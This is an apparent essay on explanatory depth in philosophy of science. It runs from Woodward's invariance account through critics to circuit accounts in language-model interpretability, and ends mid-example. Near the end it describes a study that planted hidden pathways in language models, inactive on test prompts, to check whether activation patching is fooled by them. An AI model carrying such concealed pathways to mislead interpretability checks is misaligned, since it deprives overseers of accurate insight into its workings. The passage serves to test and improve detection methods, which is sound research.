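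Hitchcock and Woodward's solution is to ask what the truth of Galileo's law depends on. According to Newton's laws, the 4.9 in h = 4.9t² is GM/2R², where M is the earth's mass and R its radius. We can put this into their canonical form by treating the coefficient as the explanandum and M and R as the explanans variables. Changing either variable would produce a different law of fall, such as h = 9.8t² if the mass doubled. Changing the variables in the joint law, by heating or compressing the gas or dropping the object from a slightly greater height, would leave Galileo's law as true as before.

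### Kitcher and unification

Philip Kitcher's account gives a clearer reason than Hempel's to think that coverage matters. Kitcher held that science improves our understanding by deriving many facts with the same few patterns of argument, which leaves fewer kinds of facts we have to accept without explanation. Newton's laws, for example, allow physicists to treat apples, comets and tides in the same way. This suggests that an explanation is deeper the more it unifies.

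Hitchcock and Woodward offer two counterexamples. One is the generalization that the faint microwave radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. This generalization has enormous scope, and one could use it to derive the temperature of any region. But it implies the same temperature everywhere, so choosing a different region does not test it, and it is unclear what intervention would. It is also fragile, because slightly different conditions in the very early universe would have made it false.

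Kitcher could probably accept this verdict. Cosmologists derive the temperature of the radiation from theories of the early universe that also account for other facts, such as how much helium there is. Those derivations unify more than the bare uniformity does, so Kitcher has his own reason to deny that the uniformity explains anything.

The other counterexample is harder for him. It involves two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, and the other in a single species of snail. Generalizations about the first circuit have a much wider scope, but both sets of generalizations may be invariant under exactly the same interventions. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that they would then explain equally deeply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this example "perhaps more controversial" than the joint law, but it seems convincing. If every other animal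 with the widespread circuit died out, the explanation of how it works in the surviving snails would be no worse.

Biologists nevertheless have a good reason to care whether a circuit is widespread. Snails and humans differ in body temperature, size and the tissue around their neurons. If the same generalizations describe the circuit in both, that is some evidence that they would still hold in a snail if someone changed its temperature or the surrounding tissue, though the human version may contain something that compensates for the differences. Wide scope may seem to make an explanation deeper partly because it is often a sign of a wide range of invariance, even if it adds nothing to depth by itself.

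Some people who value coverage have possible systems in mind. Weslake agrees about the snails, but he holds that an explanation is deeper in one respect if it fits a wider range of possible systems. This would allow sciences such as biology to explain some things more deeply than fundamental physics does. The *Encyclopedia* describes a similar argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defended everyday psychology partly because it would also apply to Martians with the right structure, if there were any. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, such Martians, if they existed, would not improve an explanation of a particular human's action.

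### A threshold or degrees

Hitchcock and Woodward also argue that unification can't account for depth without losing its solutions to other problems. One of these problems is why Mr. Jones's birth control pills don't explain his failure to get pregnant. Kitcher answered that a system of explanations that cites the pills is less unified than one that always explains a man's failure to get pregnant by citing his sex. Similarly, he argued that although one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, the shadow doesn't explain the height, because the most unified system doesn't explain lengths by shadows.

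Both answers assume that a less unified explanation is not an explanation. But Galileo's law unifies less than Newton's laws, which unify less than relativity. On that assumption, only relativity would explain why a stone takes two seconds to fall, and perhaps not even relativity, if physicists find a more unified theory. If less unified explanations are merely shallower, Galileo's law counts as an explanation again, but so do the pills. So Kitcher apparently can't set a threshold of unification that excludes the pills and still count Galileo's law as a shallower explanation.

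Kitcher may be able to avoid this problem by saying that a derivation explains if it abridges one that belongs to the most unified system, and that it explains more deeply the more of the full derivation it retains. Galileo's law would then explain something, because it abridges the Newtonian derivation by taking the figure of 4.9 for granted. The pills and the shadow would explain nothing, because the full explanation of why Mr. Jones isn't pregnant doesn't mention pills, and the full explanation of the flagpole's height, which presumably starts with the people who made it, doesn't mention its shadow.

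A problem with this reply is that one can't know whether the plant equation explains anything without knowing whether it abridges the best theory of plant growth, which perhaps nobody has yet. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, a grower can find out by giving some plants more water. The revised account also probably no longer measures depth by unification, since how much of a derivation an explanation retains is not the same as how many facts it unifies.

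### Lewis and causal histories

In David Lewis's theory, explanation comes in degrees. Lewis writes in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. He imagines a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, some going back to the driver's childhood, and there are steps between them and the crash, such as the swerve and the skid. The whole explanation would be the whole truth about this history, which nobody is likely ever to know, so actual explanations give more or less of it.

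Hitchcock and Woodward picture the event as a point at the top of a page, with lines for the causal chains that lead up to it. Filling in more of these lines adds to the explanation. In the plant example, one could explain how the water affected the plant's growth, or why the plant got so much water, perhaps by describing the weather. They accept that such additions improve an explanation, but they think one can also improve it by showing in more detail how the effect depends on a single cause, which Lewis leaves out.

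The omission comes from Lewis's theory of causation, which he built from claims that if one event had not occurred, another would not have occurred either. Like the bare causal statement about the charged wire, each such claim answers just one what-if question. Suppose the car was going at 50 kilometres an hour and the other car was 40 metres away. "The car's speed caused the crash" implies that the crash would not have happened without that speed. A formula for skidding answers many such questions. If the coefficient of friction on the ice is 0.1, the car needs about 98 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, but only about 35 metres from 30, so at the lower speed it would have stopped in time.

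Lewis has some room to accommodate this. He writes that explanatory information "comes in many shapes and sizes", and that not all of it is equally valuable. One can explain an event by saying that the process behind it was a case of resonance, without naming any particular cause, or explain a suspicious death by saying that it was not the result of a plot. Including information about how an effect varies with its cause would be a small step. But Lewis denied that information about covering laws is part of explanatory information, even though laws may help to establish what caused what. Hitchcock and Woodward suspect that he would have said the same about their generalizations, and they think this would have left him without the resources he needed for an account of depth.

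Lewis came closer to their view in *Causation As Influence* (2000), where he revised his theory of causation to handle cases in which an effect would have occurred even without its cause. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw affects exactly when and how the bottle shatters, but not whether it does. Lewis therefore considers "alterations" of an event, which are versions of it, or close alternatives to it, that differ slightly in time or manner. One event influences another if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of the first would have led to a range of alterations of the second, at least some of which differ from one another.

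Another of Lewis's cases shows how similar this is to asking what-if questions. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer when orders conflict, advance. Either order alone would have been enough. But if the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas the same change to the sergeant's order would have made no difference. So only the major's order influenced what they did.

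Hitchcock and Woodward note that Lewis's requirement that some alterations of the effect differ corresponds to their own requirement that a generalization survive testing interventions. They think Lewis could have adopted most of their account of depth if he had counted the whole pattern of influence as explanatory information. However, he would have had to look beyond nearby alterations. Newton's laws are deeper than Galileo's partly because they hold under changes such as doubling the earth's mass, which is hardly a "not-too-distant" alteration.

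### Explanations that are not causal

Some explanations of generalizations don't fit the pattern of Newton and Galileo, because nobody could intervene on the factors they cite. For example, whether orbits are stable depends on the number of dimensions of space-time. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that such non-causal explanations still have to answer what-if questions, and they compare this idea with the philosopher Mark Steiner's account of mathematical proofs. Steiner held that a proof explains a theorem if we can replace the object it concerns with another and see how the theorem changes.

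A proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction illustrates this. If it were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². But 2 appears an even number of times among the prime factors of a² and an odd number of times among those of 2b², which is impossible. If we replace 2 with 4, whose square root is a whole number, the proof fails because 4 contributes two factors of 2. The proof therefore shows what the result depends on, although it makes no sense to intervene on the number 2.

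In other cases an intervention is possible but the dependence is still mathematical. The *Encyclopedia* gives the example of the bridges of Königsberg, which nobody could cross in a single walk that used each bridge exactly once. Building another bridge could have changed this, but the connection between the layout and the possible walks is mathematical. Saatsi and Pexton illustrate their case for dropping the causal requirement with an explanation of Kleiber's law, according to which an animal's metabolic rate rises with the three-quarter power of its mass. An animal 16 times as heavy as another thus uses about 8 times as much energy.

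The philosopher Nicholas Emmerson extends Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth to metaphysics. Emmerson's simplest example is explaining why Jeff Bezos, with a fortune of $182 billion, is a billionaire. One could cite the generalization that anyone worth $182 billion is a billionaire, or that anyone worth at least $1 billion is. Emmerson argues that the two have the same scope, since both would hold of anyone else put in Bezos's place. But if Bezos's fortune fell to $150 billion, only the second would still explain why he is a billionaire, so Emmerson considers it deeper.

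The second explanation does seem better, but the example doesn't separate range from scope very well. If scope is the number of things that satisfy the "if" part, the second generalization has the wider scope, because far more people are worth at least $1 billion than exactly $182 billion. The fall to $150 billion also isn't a testing intervention, since Bezos remains a billionaire. To meet Hitchcock and Woodward's threshold, the second generalization must also imply that people worth less than $1 billion are not billionaires. With that addition it does, but the corresponding addition to the first generalization would make that one false, as with the two readings of the claim about Mr. Jones's pills.

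Emmerson's more ambitious example concerns what makes objects identical or distinct. One proposal is that objects are identical if they share all their qualities. Max Black imagined a world containing only two exactly similar spheres some distance apart, which are distinct although they share all their qualities. A rival proposal, that objects are distinct if they stand in a relation such as being five metres apart, correctly implies that the spheres are distinct. But it fails if two exactly similar objects can occupy the same place. Erica Shumener has proposed a third account, based on quantitative relations, to cover this case too. Emmerson argues that each proposal is deeper than the one before because it holds under more changes to the two objects.

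Emmerson acknowledges that these proposals contradict one another, so at most one can be true. Galileo's law can fail on Mars and still explain a fall on Earth, but an account of identity is supposed to hold in every possible case, so a single counterexample refutes it. Emmerson replies that metaphysicians can assume each proposal for the sake of argument and see how many changes it survives. This is a reasonable way to test the proposals, but the ones that fail are false rather than shallow.

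## Objections about irrelevant detail and the choice of variables

An explanation sometimes answers more what-if questions only because it includes information irrelevant to why the explanandum occurred. Critics argue that in such cases Hitchcock and Woodward's account ranks the wrong explanation higher, or at least fails to identify the better one.

### The law of areas explained twice

Imbert's example is Kepler's law of areas, which has two explanations that the subset test does not rank. The earth moves faster when it is nearer the sun. It travels at 30.3 kilometres a second in early January, when it is about 147.1 million kilometres away, and at 29.3 in early July, when it is 152.1 million kilometres away. In both months, the line from the sun to the earth sweeps out about 2.23 billion square kilometres a second, which is half the distance times the speed.

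One explanation uses angular momentum. If a planet of mass m is at distance r from the sun and moves with speed v at an angle α to the line between them, the line sweeps out area at the rate

dA/dt = ½rv sin α

The planet's angular momentum about the sun is L = mrv sin α, which is 2m times the rate at which the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out area. Newton's second law implies that L changes at a rate equal to the torque, which is r times the part of the force perpendicular to that line. The sun's gravity acts along the line, so the torque is zero, and both L and the rate at which the line sweeps out area stay constant.

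The same reasoning gives the effects of other forces. If a force pushed the earth forward along its orbit, adding a millimetre per second to its speed every second, the line would sweep out area about 0.3 percent faster after a day. The theorem also covers systems of several bodies, because the torques the bodies exert on one another cancel.

The other explanation is Newton's geometrical proof. Put the sun at (0, 0), and suppose that a planet moves from (11, −2) to (10, 0) in one unit of time. If no force acted on it, it would reach (9, 2) in the next unit, and the line from the sun would sweep out a triangle with an area of 10 in each unit. Suppose instead that at (10, 0) the planet receives a sudden pull towards the sun, which shifts its next position by some distance k in that direction, to (9 − k, 2). The new triangle has the same base of 10 and height of 2, so its area is still 10, whatever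 k is. The proof therefore does not depend on the exact relation between force and acceleration. Newton treated the sun's continuous pull as the limit of many small pulls like this one.

### Large and strict invariance

Imbert distinguishes the large invariance of a generalization, which Hitchcock and Woodward call its range of invariance, from the strict invariance of an explanation. Strict invariance is the set of circumstances in which the explanation's premises are true and the explanandum would therefore be unchanged. An explanation with wide strict invariance answers many "would-still" questions, such as whether the areas would still be equal if forces produced twice as much acceleration. Imbert proposes that explanations with wider strict invariance are deeper.

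The two kinds of invariance tend to conflict. Widening a generalization's large invariance usually means adding more physics to it, whereas widening strict invariance means removing from the premises everything the explanandum does not need. The philosopher Michael Strevens likewise holds that removing what makes no difference deepens an explanation. Imbert admits that strict invariance cannot be the only standard, because by that standard the best explanation of any fact would be the fact itself.

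Imbert concludes that Woodward's criterion is better suited to control than to explanation. An engineer who wants to steer light through optical fibres can use one general relation for every fibre, even if it includes information not needed in a particular case. But someone who hopes to see a green flash, a spot of green light that sometimes appears above the sun at sunset, wants to know all the conditions under which it would still appear, and leaving out everything irrelevant helps with this.

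Whether the law of areas illustrates a real conflict depends on what we want to explain. Hitchcock and Woodward's canonical form requires a variable Y, so we have to say what other values it could have had. Suppose Y is how quickly the rate of sweeping changes, which is zero for the planets but could have been any other number. The geometrical proof shows that Y is zero if the force points at the sun, but it cannot give the value of Y for a sideways force. The angular momentum theorem can, but only with the exact relation between force and acceleration, so that relation is relevant to this Y.

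Suppose instead that Y has only two values, equal areas and unequal areas. Newton also proved the converse of his result, that if a body sweeps out equal areas around a point, the force on it is directed at that point. With this addition, the geometrical explanation answers every question about the new Y that the theorem does. It would also still hold if a force produced a different amount of acceleration, while Newton's second law would not. Such a change is hard to think of as an intervention, but if it counts as one, the geometrical explanation passes the subset test. It is then deeper on Hitchcock and Woodward's account, as Imbert says it is.

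Imbert anticipates part of this reply by pointing out that the change in the rate of sweeping is a genuine physical quantity, not one invented as an objection to Woodward. He concludes that facts of the same physical kind can require different sorts of explanation. This seems right, but Hitchcock and Woodward can accept it as long as they specify Y. The drawback is that their ranking then depends on the choice of Y, which the question "Why does the law of areas hold?" does not determine.

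### Fine-tuning and the flatness of space

Physicists appeal to something like strict invariance when they complain that a model is finely tuned, meaning that a small change in one of its parameters would greatly change what the model is supposed to explain. In *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, Feraz Azhar and Abraham Loeb turn this complaint into a measure of depth. For each parameter, they take the range R of values it could have and the range r over which the observed quantity would not change significantly. The degree of fine-tuning is

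G = log10(R/r)

and the depth of an explanation with n parameters is

D = 1/[(1 + G1)(1 + G2)...(1 + Gn)]

If the observed quantity would stay the same over a parameter's whole range, G is 0, and with no other parameters the depth is 1. If it would stay the same over a tenth of the range, the depth is ½, and over a thousandth, ¼.

Azhar and Loeb's main example is the flatness of space. On large scales, space obeys Euclid's geometry if the density of the universe equals a critical value. The ratio of the actual density to the critical value is now within about 0.003 of 1. In the big bang model of the early 1970s, deviations from 1 grow as the universe expands. To be this small today, the deviation must have been less than about 10⁻⁵² when the universe was 10⁻³⁴ seconds old.

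According to the theory of cosmic inflation, the universe expanded extremely fast before that time, which shrank any deviation. Cosmologists measure this expansion in e-folds, each of which stretches distances by a factor of about 2.7 and reduces the deviation by a factor of about 7.4. The values in the following table were calculated with Azhar and Loeb's formulas, assuming that the initial ratio could have been anything from 0 to 10.

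| Model | Range of initial ratios that fit | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Big bang without inflation | about 10⁻⁵² | 0.02 |
| 30 e-folds of inflation | about 10⁻²⁶ | 0.04 |
| 50 e-folds | about 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 |
| 60 e-folds | about 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 61 e-folds | about 9.8 | 0.99 |

These figures depend on the choice of scale, as do other measures of the length of a range. If we measured the initial deviation on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10, nearly half the range would fit the observations without inflation, and the older model's depth would rise from 0.02 to about 0.75. Azhar and Loeb say they chose a linear scale mainly because it is simple and resembles how physicists judge such cases.

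The measure also makes explanations shallower as the data improve. In another example, Azhar and Loeb draw random samples from a known probability distribution, then explain the averages of the samples and of their squares by citing a distribution of the same form. The depth is 0.58 with a hundred samples but 0.22 with ten million, because more data narrow the range over which the parameter can vary. It seems odd that more precise measurement makes a correct explanation shallower. Azhar and Loeb stress that the measure is useful for comparing explanations of the same data, which avoids the worst of this problem.

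Azhar and Loeb also distinguish their idea of depth from Hitchcock and Woodward's. For Hitchcock and Woodward, the relation Y = g(X) should continue to hold when X changes, whereas Azhar and Loeb hold that the value of Y itself should stay much the same. Taken alone, their measure would therefore give the highest possible score to an explanation that cites Mr. Jones's pills as the reason he did not get pregnant, since he would not get pregnant whatever dose he took. Azhar and Loeb reply that they consider only parameters that play an important part in a model. This excludes the pills, but one must then already know what is relevant before measuring depth.

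Wolf and Duerr (2023), in *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation*, apply Hitchcock and Woodward's account to cosmic inflation. They want to show that cosmologists had good reason to work on the theory while there was still little evidence for it, partly because it promised deeper explanations. If changes in initial conditions count as interventions, they argue, the older model's explanation of the universe's flatness holds under very few of them, while inflation's holds under a great many.

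They make a similar argument about the radiation left over from the big bang, whose temperature is the same in every direction to within about one part in 100,000. In the older model, most of the regions it comes from had never been in contact, so cosmologists had to assume that the universe began in a uniform state. In inflationary models, those regions grew out of one small patch.

The argument about flatness does not follow from the 2003 account, which requires the generalization to hold when the initial density changes but does not require space to stay flat. The older model's equations do hold under such a change. They imply that if the density had differed from the critical value by one part in 10⁵⁰ when the universe was 10⁻³⁴ seconds old, space would be strongly curved today. Supporters of inflation accept this, because they use the same equations for everything that happened after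 inflation ended.

Inflation may still be deeper by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard because, if the theory is true, it shows how flatness depends on the length of the rapid expansion. We can use it to work out how curved space might have been after 50 e-folds instead of 60, whereas the older model has no variable for the length of the expansion. Inflation would then improve on the older model by adding a variable, as Newton improved on Galileo.

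Wolf and Duerr also raise a difficulty, which they trace to Hitchcock and Woodward's own paper. It is unclear what it would mean to intervene on the initial conditions of the whole universe, since nothing outside it could act on it. They therefore use a broader notion of robustness, from the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski, which allows changes that no intervention could produce. They defend it on the practical ground that cosmologists will almost certainly never observe the universe's first moments directly, so it is risky to rely on a theory that needs exact initial conditions. This is a good reason to work on inflation, but an explanation can be safe to rely on when the initial conditions are unknown and still show little about what flatness depends on.

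### Variables that are too fine or too coarse

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) raises a related objection about the choice of variables, arguing that by the 2003 standard coarse explanations are never better than more detailed ones. A full description of a car's engine, for example, answers every question that a relation like Haavelmo's between throttle and speed does, and also answers questions about what would happen if a part failed. Yet many philosophers think that coarse explanations are sometimes better, and not only because they are easier to use. Ecologists, for instance, may explain a shortage of rabbits by citing an increase in the number of foxes, without saying where each fox was.

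Marcellesi's case of water in a freezer suggests that a more detailed explanation is not always better. If someone asks why the water is frozen, saying that the freezer is below freezing seems better than giving its exact temperature.

Woodward later tried to account for such judgments with a requirement of proportionality, which he adapted from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Under this requirement, a cause should be specific enough to account for its effect, but no more specific. In Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets sees a scarlet one and pecks. It seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet.

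In 2010, Woodward defined a proportional explanation as one that gives accurate information about when each value of the effect would occur, and no other information. Different values of the cause should therefore go with different values of the effect. Franklin-Hall tests this definition with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable meets the definition as well as "red or not red" does, and the definition gives no reason to prefer "red".

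An obvious remedy is to require that the values of the cause cover all the possibilities, but this favours explanations that leave out what actually caused the effect. "Red or not red" is better than "scarlet or cyan", which covers only two colours. But the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain, so a more complete variable has the value "yes" if the target is red or any of these other things happens, and "no" otherwise. By the same reasoning, it is better to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red or one of the other things happened. Similarly, the best explanation of the rabbit shortage would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit flu, or an earthquake that buried the warrens.

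Franklin-Hall then considers whether stability could prevent this. A red target makes the pigeon peck only if there is light and the pigeon can see. Food may make it peck only if the air carries the smell. The combined variable's relation to pecking depends on all these background conditions, so it is less stable than that of "red". But we can build the conditions into the variable, so that it has the value "yes" if there is a red target and light and a working eye, or food and moving air, and so on. The resulting explanation is proportional, complete and perfectly stable, but we learn almost nothing from it about why this pigeon pecked.

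Franklin-Hall blames the problem on Woodward's willingness to accept any variable with at least two values. Woodward excludes variables such as "raven, trout or kitten", but not one with the values scarlet and cyan, since someone could change a target from one to the other. He could accept only variables that stand for natural properties, but he wants to avoid such metaphysical commitments. John Campbell prefers variables that people can currently manipulate. The best explanation would then change whenever someone invented a new instrument, and it is unclear how to explain the behavior of stars, which people cannot manipulate.

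### Woodward's revised requirement

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts that the scarlet-and-cyan example refutes his definition and offers a new one. He now holds that, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully shows how the explanandum depends on its causes. Suppose the freezer is at −18 °C and ordinary pressure, and we want to know why the water is frozen rather than liquid. The table compares four ways of citing the temperature.

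| Cause cited | What if it were −10 °C? | What if it were 5 °C? | What if it were 20 °C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −18 °C, as opposed to any other temperature | Liquid (wrong) | Liquid | Liquid |
| −18 °C, as opposed to 5 °C | No answer | Liquid | No answer |
| Below 0 °C, as opposed to above | Frozen | Liquid | Liquid |
| The exact temperature, with a rule covering every value | Frozen | Liquid | Liquid |

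"Below 0 °C" does better than the first two and exactly as well as the rule for every temperature, so the new requirement favours neither the finer variable nor the coarser one here.

An example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober led Woodward to drop his demand that different values of the cause go with different values of the effect. In the example, Y is 6 whether X is 3 or 22. It would be absurd to say that X's being 3 is a poor explanation of Y's being 6 just because 22 would have had the same result.

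Woodward introduces conditional irrelevance to say when a coarse variable is good enough. Fine variables are irrelevant to Y, conditional on a coarse variable, if changing them further would not affect Y once an intervention has fixed the coarse one. For example, once the freezer is set below 0 °C, its exact temperature makes no difference to whether the water is frozen. Similarly, it would take more than 10²³ numbers to describe the positions and momenta of all the molecules in a litre of air, but these details make almost no difference to how the air behaves as a whole once its temperature and a few other quantities are fixed.

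Total cholesterol fails this test if LDL and HDL have opposite effects on heart disease, which is why splitting it made the generalization more invariant. Temperature passes only if every arrangement of molecules compatible with a given temperature has the same effect on Y. It is not enough that several arrangements can produce that temperature.

Woodward replies that food, tickling and the colour of the target are distinct variables, because any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. An explanation that keeps them separate shows what would happen if someone blindfolded the pigeon and then tickled it. An explanation that uses the combined variable cannot show this, because that variable does not distinguish between the ways of making the pigeon peck. Explanations with several variables therefore meet Woodward's requirement better than those that combine them.

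Franklin-Hall had considered this kind of answer and objected that if explanations can contain many variables, the best one would presumably describe the pigeon in microscopic detail. Woodward replies that an explanation has to show the answers to what-if questions, so one that nobody has produced does not count. In the mid-1950s, the physicist Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, the ability of some materials to conduct electricity without resistance. He had helped to create the theory of how electrons interact, from which superconductivity presumably follows. But nobody had yet shown how it follows, and John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for doing so.

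This seems a fair description of what scientists want from an explanation, but it only partly answers Franklin-Hall's question about which explanation would be better if both were available. Woodward answers that the coarse explanation would be no worse when the fine details are conditionally irrelevant. He does not claim that it would be better, and he acknowledges that the details are rarely completely irrelevant.

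### Blanchard's defence of moderate abstraction

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that moderately coarse explanations are better. He starts from the idea that an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the explanandum. "Red, as opposed to not red" identifies every such intervention that "scarlet, as opposed to cyan" does, because changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red. It also identifies others, such as changing the target to green.

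The combined variable does not improve on "red" in the same way. If we say that the pigeon pecked because it saw red or because someone fed or tickled it, we leave open that someone was tickling it, so we cannot tell whether changing the colour alone would have stopped the pecking. Blanchard therefore holds that covering more possibilities improves an explanation only if they are alternatives to those already covered, as green is to cyan. Tickling is not an alternative to seeing red, since both can happen at once.

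This makes the combined variable no better than "red", but not yet worse. Blanchard adds a principle, Specificity, on which an explanation is worse if it cites, as possible causes, things that nobody could have changed to prevent the explanandum. Nobody had tickled or fed this pigeon, so preventing anyone from doing so would have made no difference. In another of his examples, Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have been enough. Saying that she threw it faster than 3 metres per second is a better explanation than giving the exact speed, but adding "or a bomb exploded nearby" makes it worse.

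Blanchard presents Specificity as a consequence of what explanations are for, but it goes beyond the what-if standard. The combined explanation makes no false claim about tickling, and Specificity counts against it only because it suggests tickling as a possibility. Specificity may also be unnecessary. An explanation that treats colour, food and tickling as separate variables and gives their actual values implies that changing the colour would have prevented the pecking, but that changing the colour while also tickling the pigeon would not. This explanation answers more questions than either "red" or the combined variable, so Hitchcock and Woodward's original account already ranks it above both.

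Woodward's revised requirement also seems to be the original standard applied to the choice of variables, not a new one. It answers the complaint that the account always favours finer variables, because details that make no difference to Y do not help answer further questions about Y. But by this standard, "below 0 °C" and the rule for every temperature are equally good explanations. Anyone who thinks "below 0 °C" is better needs a second standard, that explanations should leave out what makes no difference. Imbert and Strevens accept such a standard, and Blanchard is inclined to agree that "red" is better than a list of every shade with its effect.

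A second standard of this kind can conflict with the first, because whether a detail makes a difference depends on which changes we consider. Under a pressure of about 1,000 bar, water freezes at roughly −9 °C, so water in a freezer at −18 °C would still be frozen, but at −5 °C it would be liquid. A generalization that relates the water's state to its exact temperature and pressure gets both cases right, while one that cites only "below 0 °C" gets the second wrong. Citing "below its freezing point" would work at any pressure, but it builds the pressure into the variable, as Franklin-Hall did with light and eyesight, and does not show how much pressure would melt the ice.

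## Stating a circuit account as a generalization

Some what-if questions in the standard examples can be answered only by calculation, because nobody can double the earth's mass or weaken the attraction between carbon dioxide molecules. With an artificial neural network, a researcher can read every quantity the network computes, change any of them and see what happens. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the only limit on such experiments is how much computation the tools need. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these experiments to work out how networks produce their outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field partly by its search for causal explanations, citing Woodward among others.

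### Activations, heads and patches

A language model takes a piece of text and gives every possible next word a score. It computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights fixed by training to compute a list of numbers, called activations, from the activations of earlier layers. Many layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. A circuit account is a claim that certain parts of the model produce a given behaviour by computing certain quantities.

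Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many texts. Patching replaces the activation with the same part's activation on another text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also describes a more targeted version, which changes a part's output to one later part but not to the others.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses sentences such as "The king from Paris said that", after which a model should score "he" above "she". A researcher can replace the activation at "king" with the activation at "queen" from a matching sentence. If the model then prefers "she", this suggests that the activation carries the gender information that the choice of pronoun depends on.

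### What the account has to specify

The claim "This head handles gender" is too vague to rank by depth. A circuit account first needs an explanandum Y, such as the score for "he" minus the score for "she". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends such measures because most effects of patching add up in the scores, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. The choice of Y also affects the range of invariance. If Y is only which of the two words scores higher, a patch that cuts the difference from 3 to 0.1 leaves Y unchanged, and a crude account will hold under many more interventions.

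The account must also specify where its variables are in the network. For "the subject's gender" to be a variable in the network, someone has to specify which activation represents it and which values count as male or female. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

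"This head affects the choice of pronoun" answers only one what-if question, like the bare statement that the wire's charge caused the field. To answer more, the account has to specify the function g, which gives the score difference for other values of the head's activation.

Finally, the account should state the range over which g is supposed to hold, how much error it allows, and which background conditions it assumes. These usually include the wording of the prompt, the presence of the other heads and the weights. Researchers may be wrong about the range, just as nineteenth-century physicists were wrong about where Maxwell's equations break down. Depth depends on the range over which the account actually holds.

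### Whether patching is an intervention

Patching fits Woodward's definition of an intervention better than most experiments do. Overwriting an activation cuts its connection with the text, as nailing the barometer's dial in place cuts its connection with the air pressure, so the researcher causes the whole change. Choosing the source text at random keeps the change from being correlated with other causes of the output. Patching an activation from "queen" into "king" would be a testing intervention on gender, but patching one from "prince" would not, because the gender stays the same.

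If X is the whole activation, the patch can affect Y only through X, but if X is gender, the patch may also affect Y in other ways, because the activation at a word presumably carries other information too. Replacing the activation at "king" with the one at "actresses" would change grammatical number as well as gender, and number might also affect the scores. Researchers reduce this problem by using texts that differ in only one respect, or by patching only part of the activation.

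The direction of the patch also matters. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, putting an activation from an altered text into a run on the original tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, and doing the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "he". Replacing one head's activation in the original run changes nothing, but restoring one head's original activation in the altered run brings "he" back. Both results are correct because the two patches test different what-if claims.

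### Activations the network never produces

A patched activation may be one that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometrical reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods of intervening on real networks produce activations that differ from the natural ones.

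This can make a patch succeed for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a network sums three units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural activations of class A turn on only the first or second unit, and those of class B turn on none. A common kind of patch adds the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation. Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay off, but the third, which computes max(0, x1 + x2 − x3 − x4), outputs 0.5. The network switches to class A, as the researcher expected, but through a unit that is never active on natural inputs.

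Woodward's definition allows this patch. The third unit lies on the path from the activation to the score, so the patch affects the score only through the activation, and its result correctly answers a what-if question. But that answer is not evidence of how the score depends on the activation in normal operation. The neighbourhood requirement helps here because it requires a generalization to hold near the actual values. An account that holds for both natural and unnatural activations has a wider range than one that holds only for natural ones, but an account that holds only for unnatural activations does not explain what the network normally does.

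Liu and Chen studied how easy such cases are to detect. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and checked that the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which of their 1.4 million interventions depended on a planted pathway. One obvious check, measuring how far a patched activation lies from the nearest natural one, did worse than chance on the pronoun task at picking out the successes that came through those pathways. Checking whether later neurons had left their usual range worked much better, but it was unreliable when Liu and Chen designed the pathway to keep every neuron within that range.

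The risk was greatest with distributed alignment search, which learns which directions within an activation to patch to get the expected answer. With the more detectable kinds of pathway in place, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one verb agreement test, where the search had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real information. So the problem may be rare with ordinary patches, although checking for neurons outside their usual range would miss pathways that keep every neuron within it.

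### A toy case with a backup head

Suppose that h is the output of one attention head, and that b is 1 if a backup head is intact and 0 if someone has removed it. The score difference Y is

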